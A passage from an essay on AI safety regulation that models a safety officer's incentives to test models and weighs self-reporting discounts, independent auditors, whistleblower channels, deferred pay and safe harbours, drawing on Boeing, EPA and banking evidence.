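The employees who acted for the FAA still depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million over managers who had pressured or interfered with these employees, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020). The problem continued after the crashes, and in a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of Boeing employees cited conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*).

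None of this shows that naming an executive failed at Boeing, because until 2024 the rule on accountable executives covered only airlines, according to the FAA. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. Boeing will then have to send the FAA a summary of its employees' confidential reports every six months. That will help only if the agency acts on what it reads, which it has not always done. The House staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

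### Discounts for companies that confess

A company deciding whether to search its old logs has more to lose than a pilot filing a report. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of an unnoticed incident and a 10% chance that outsiders would discover it, searching raised the expected penalty from 4 to 40.

The state could make searching cheaper than silence by cutting the penalty for a self-reported incident to less than 20. Or it could cut that penalty only to 150 and raise the penalty for an unreported incident to 2,000, so that silence would cost an expected 40 and searching would cost 30. Arlen and Kraakman favour something like the second approach, with high penalties that are reduced for companies that police themselves. They would leave substantial liability even for a company that had met all its duties.

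Environmental law provides some evidence on whether such discounts work. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and fix it. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

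Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found itself in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). They reported that the disclosed violations were typically minor, often a failure to file a report or keep a record. These companies may have had few serious violations, or they may have disclosed the minor ones and kept quiet about the rest.

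Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. In a later study, they found that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, so at least some of the disclosures seem to have been sincere. But Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford studied Michigan factories and found little sign that environmental audits improved compliance in the long run.

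The link with inspections fits the arithmetic, because a discount for confessing is worth little to a company that does not expect to be caught. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident only one time in a hundred, the expected cost of silence would be 4 even with a penalty of 2,000, and a company would not pay 30 to confess. Coffee (2022), a critic of how lightly American law treats corporate crime, says companies rarely report their own misconduct despite legal incentives.

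### Can a company buy immunity?

The main objection to such discounts is that a company could plan to break the rules, confess and pay less. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that discounts for self-reporting or compliance programmes can increase the harm to society by making misconduct more profitable.

Suppose an AI company gains 10 by launching before it has secured its test environment, with a 20% chance of an incident. If the penalty is 200 and an incident has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the company expects to pay 4 and make a profit of 6. If the state cuts the penalty for self-reported incidents to 15, the company can report any incident and expect to pay only 3. Its expected profit rises to 7, so the discount rewards the careless launch.

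The version with higher penalties avoids this problem. If a self-reported incident costs 150 and a hidden one costs 2,000, the company expects to pay at least 30 for a launch that earns it 10. It would do better to secure the test environment first. The objection is therefore much stronger against a discount from a penalty that was already too low than against a surcharge for concealment. *Battle for Our Souls* (2022), which Arlen co-wrote, likewise calls for penalties that remove the expected profit from misconduct and give companies a reason to report themselves.

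A related risk is that a company gets credit for a compliance programme that looks good but achieves little. Coffee complains of generous reductions for programmes that had failed. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that countries should not exempt a company just because it has adopted an apparently effective programme. An AI company with a long safety framework should not get a reduction if it cancelled the relevant test.

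A discount on the company's penalties may not help the officer, or may help her too much. The economists Angelucci and Han note that corporate reporting schemes often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report their own misconduct are rare. An AI law could protect an officer from penalties for what she found and reported, but not for releasing the model anyway. A hospital harmed by a model should still be able to claim full compensation, however much the state reduces the penalties.

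A narrow protection like this would help when a fix fails. In the earlier model, the risk of a failed fix raised the total cost of testing from 2 to 2.8. The penalty for an officer who reported the problem and honestly tried to fix it might fall from 200 to 20 if a court treated her as if she had not known the fix had failed. The total cost of testing would then be 2.08. She would have little reason to fear finding a problem she might not be able to fix, although a court would have to decide whether she had really tried.

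### An auditor who can recognise an empty test

Outside auditors make it more likely that the officer is penalised for a missing or weak test. In the earlier example, the weak test cost her 0.3 in all, compared with 2 for the real one. If an auditor recognises one weak test in four, a penalty of 6.8 removes the weak test's advantage. No penalty is large enough if the auditor never recognises weak tests.

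The auditor can't do this from a summary of results. She needs the instructions that the company gave its contractors and the list of tests that staff proposed, including those that managers rejected. She also needs to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether its safeguards were on. Finally, she needs the complete transcripts, which might show that the model kept failing because someone had given it a password that didn't work.

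She could also run the company's test on a model known to be capable of breaking into networks. If that model also fails the test, the test could not have found the danger. This would cost money and require access to the company's systems, but it would settle some arguments between experts that could otherwise go on indefinitely.

It would not settle all of them. Regulators ask for "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what those are. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace depend on engineers specifying the ways a system might fail, which they often can't do for a general-purpose AI model. An auditor can recognise a bad test for a known danger more easily than a missing test for a danger nobody has thought of.

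Who pays an auditor probably matters as much as what the auditor sees. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a randomly chosen group. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

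The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI evaluation. Still, a regulator could copy the arrangement by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditor itself. Trout and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, which would give the regulator a list to choose from.

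Auditors inside the company have a harder job. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer named Kucera who had to prepare General Electric engines for tests and also run those tests on behalf of the FAA. He thought this was improper. An AI company would create the same conflict if the team that trained a model also certified its evaluation. Even an outside auditor may be lenient with a developer she hopes will hire her, so a regulator might want to ban auditors from joining developers they have audited for a time.

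### Warnings that go around the officer

When an employee warns the board or a regulator directly, someone is more likely to trace a later disaster to the officer. The warning may also prevent the disaster if the recipient can act. Direct warnings help most when the officer doesn't want to know about the risk. California's SB 53 already protects some AI whistleblowers.

Rewards can make people more willing to come forward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large corporate frauds in the United States were exposed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ from those industries in other ways. A reward based on recovered money also would not suit a model that has not yet caused a financial loss, and it would give employees a reason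 to delay reporting a problem until the reward was larger.

Boeing had a reporting channel that did not work properly. An expert panel required by Congress conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing staff. It reported in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* that managers could investigate complaints from within their own chain of command. Employees doubted that the anonymous channel was really anonymous and mostly preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these informal warnings, and the employees who gave them did not always learn the outcome. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

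One of these was that Boeing should document and track safety concerns that staff raise informally. A law for AI companies could go further and require the officer to answer each serious warning in writing within, say, ten days. She would have to state what she had decided, why, and who had agreed, and send a copy to the board. Under such a law, the OpenAI executives who told two employees that tests had to move quickly would have had to explain to the directors why speed outweighed better monitoring.

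A written duty to respond penalises the officer for silence and makes it harder for her to claim that nobody warned her. But she could satisfy it with a standard reply that the company takes all concerns seriously, or let trivial warnings pile up until the serious ones were hard to find. The board or regulator would therefore need to read a sample of the exchanges and speak to the people who had raised the concerns.

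Boards should not treat a low number of warnings as good news. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. But a company that punished an officer for a rise in warnings would give her a reason to discourage them.

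### Pay that depends on the launch date

In the earlier calculation, F is what the officer loses by fixing a model, and it includes her bonus for launching on time. Suppose the bonus accounts for 3 of F's 5. If the company stops tying her pay to the launch date, she will accept a free test report once her penalty for ignorance exceeds 20 instead of 50, and she will pay for a test once it exceeds 70 instead of 100. The company can make this change without any new law.

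Boeing's incentives, by contrast, discouraged looking for safety problems. After the 737 MAX's first flight, the company gave its chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule, according to the House staff's report. In 2022, after the crashes had led Boeing to make safety a public priority, product safety still determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses, according to the expert panel's calculation.

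Banks also hold back part of an executive's bonus for several years, and can cancel it or demand it back if problems emerge. This raises her penalty whether or not she knew about them, and she can still lose money after she changes jobs. British banks have reported such pay cuts, which shows that the threat is real but doesn't show that bankers have become more careful. In October 2025 British regulators shortened the deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years, partly to make London more attractive to them.

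In a laboratory experiment that the Bank of England published in 2018, participants took less risk when they could lose a bonus later. The effect weakened when they had to reach a performance target to earn the bonus. A safety officer with a deferred bonus and a fixed launch date would be in a similar position to the participants who had a target.

Executives can also become less willing to admit a mistake when the company can take back their pay. In an experiment, Jonathan Pyzoha asked financial executives whether they would agree to correct a company's past accounts when the correction could cost them pay they had already received. Those with more of their pay at stake were less willing. An AI officer might resist searching old logs for the same reason. The company could reduce this problem by taking back pay for skipped tests and hidden findings, but not for a failure she discovered and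 reported herself.

Companies can also undo the effect by raising salaries or promising to reimburse executives for what they lose. Admati and colleagues find that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on both managers and the company. A regulator would therefore have to see the whole contract, including any shares. At an AI company whose value depends on its next model, shares that an executive can't sell for five years may still give her a strong reason to launch.

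### Safe harbours and shared databases for AI

A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for someone who tests, reports or repairs in a specified way. Several recent American proposals would give AI developers one, but the conditions attached matter a great deal.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, a developer would have to publish documentation about its model, including known failures, and update the documentation within 30 days of discovering a new failure. A company that looked for fewer failures would have fewer to publish. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have a similar weakness if a developer could qualify with a safety report about easy tests.

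*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear power, where American law limits what the industry must pay after an accident. The paper suggests that a limit on liability could encourage AI companies to accept strict standards and certification. It also cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that how the country governed nuclear power had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even though companies followed formal procedures. A limit on liability also lowers the penalty for ignorance, so it would help only if companies lost that protection when they failed to look for risks.

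Other proposals would protect the people who report rather than the company that built the model. Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, to run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents modelled on the pilots' system. They would make disclosure of severe incidents compulsory, much as aviation excludes accidents from its protection. They also want insurers to build a shared database from public information and their customers' claims. An insurer that saw the same failure at three companies could warn a fourth, or charge it more until it ran the relevant test.

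*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities and near misses to governments, independent experts and each other. Existing databases mostly recorded harm that had already happened. Only developers that contributed would receive safety information from the others, which would reward a company for looking for risks without reducing anyone's penalty. A company could contribute trivial incidents to get access to its competitors' serious ones, so somebody would have to check what each developer sent.

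In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Such sharing might have led other companies to check their logs sooner in 2026. But the information stays within the industry, so regulators can't use it.

Another proposal, from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), is to protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. An officer who skipped a test would then have to worry that an outsider might run it. These researchers could usually test only released models, so the protection would not replace testing before launch or reveal much about internal prototypes.

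### The launch decision again

Suppose a legislature combines several of these rules. It requires a test for break-ins before any launch, with a penalty of 5 for an officer who skips it or runs an empty one. The regulator chooses the auditors, who catch half of all missing tests and a quarter of weak ones. The company has stopped paying a bonus for launching on time, which lowers the cost of a fix from 5 to 2. The penalty after a disaster remains 200 if the officer knew of the failure and 20 if she did not. Her expected costs change as follows:

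| What the officer does | Before | Under the combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Runs a weak test and fixes what it finds | 0.66 | 1.85 |
| Runs a real test and fixes what it finds | 2 | 1.4 |
| Runs a real test and releases the model regardless | 5 | 5 |

The real test has gone from costing five times as much as skipping it to being her cheapest choice.

Three weeks before the launch, her evaluation team offers her the test. She can still refuse, but she has to give written reasons that the board will see, and the auditor will see the offer. If she agrees and the model breaks into the network, she reports the result and delays the launch. She loses no bonus, and she has some protection if a repair made in good faith turns out to be incomplete. If the chief executive wants to launch anyway, she has the authority to stop it.

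She might still prefer a weak test if the auditors were less capable. If they recognised only one weak test in ten, a weak test would cost her 1.1, again less than the real test. A larger penalty could make up for this, but it would also fall on honest officers whose tests an auditor wrongly judged weak.
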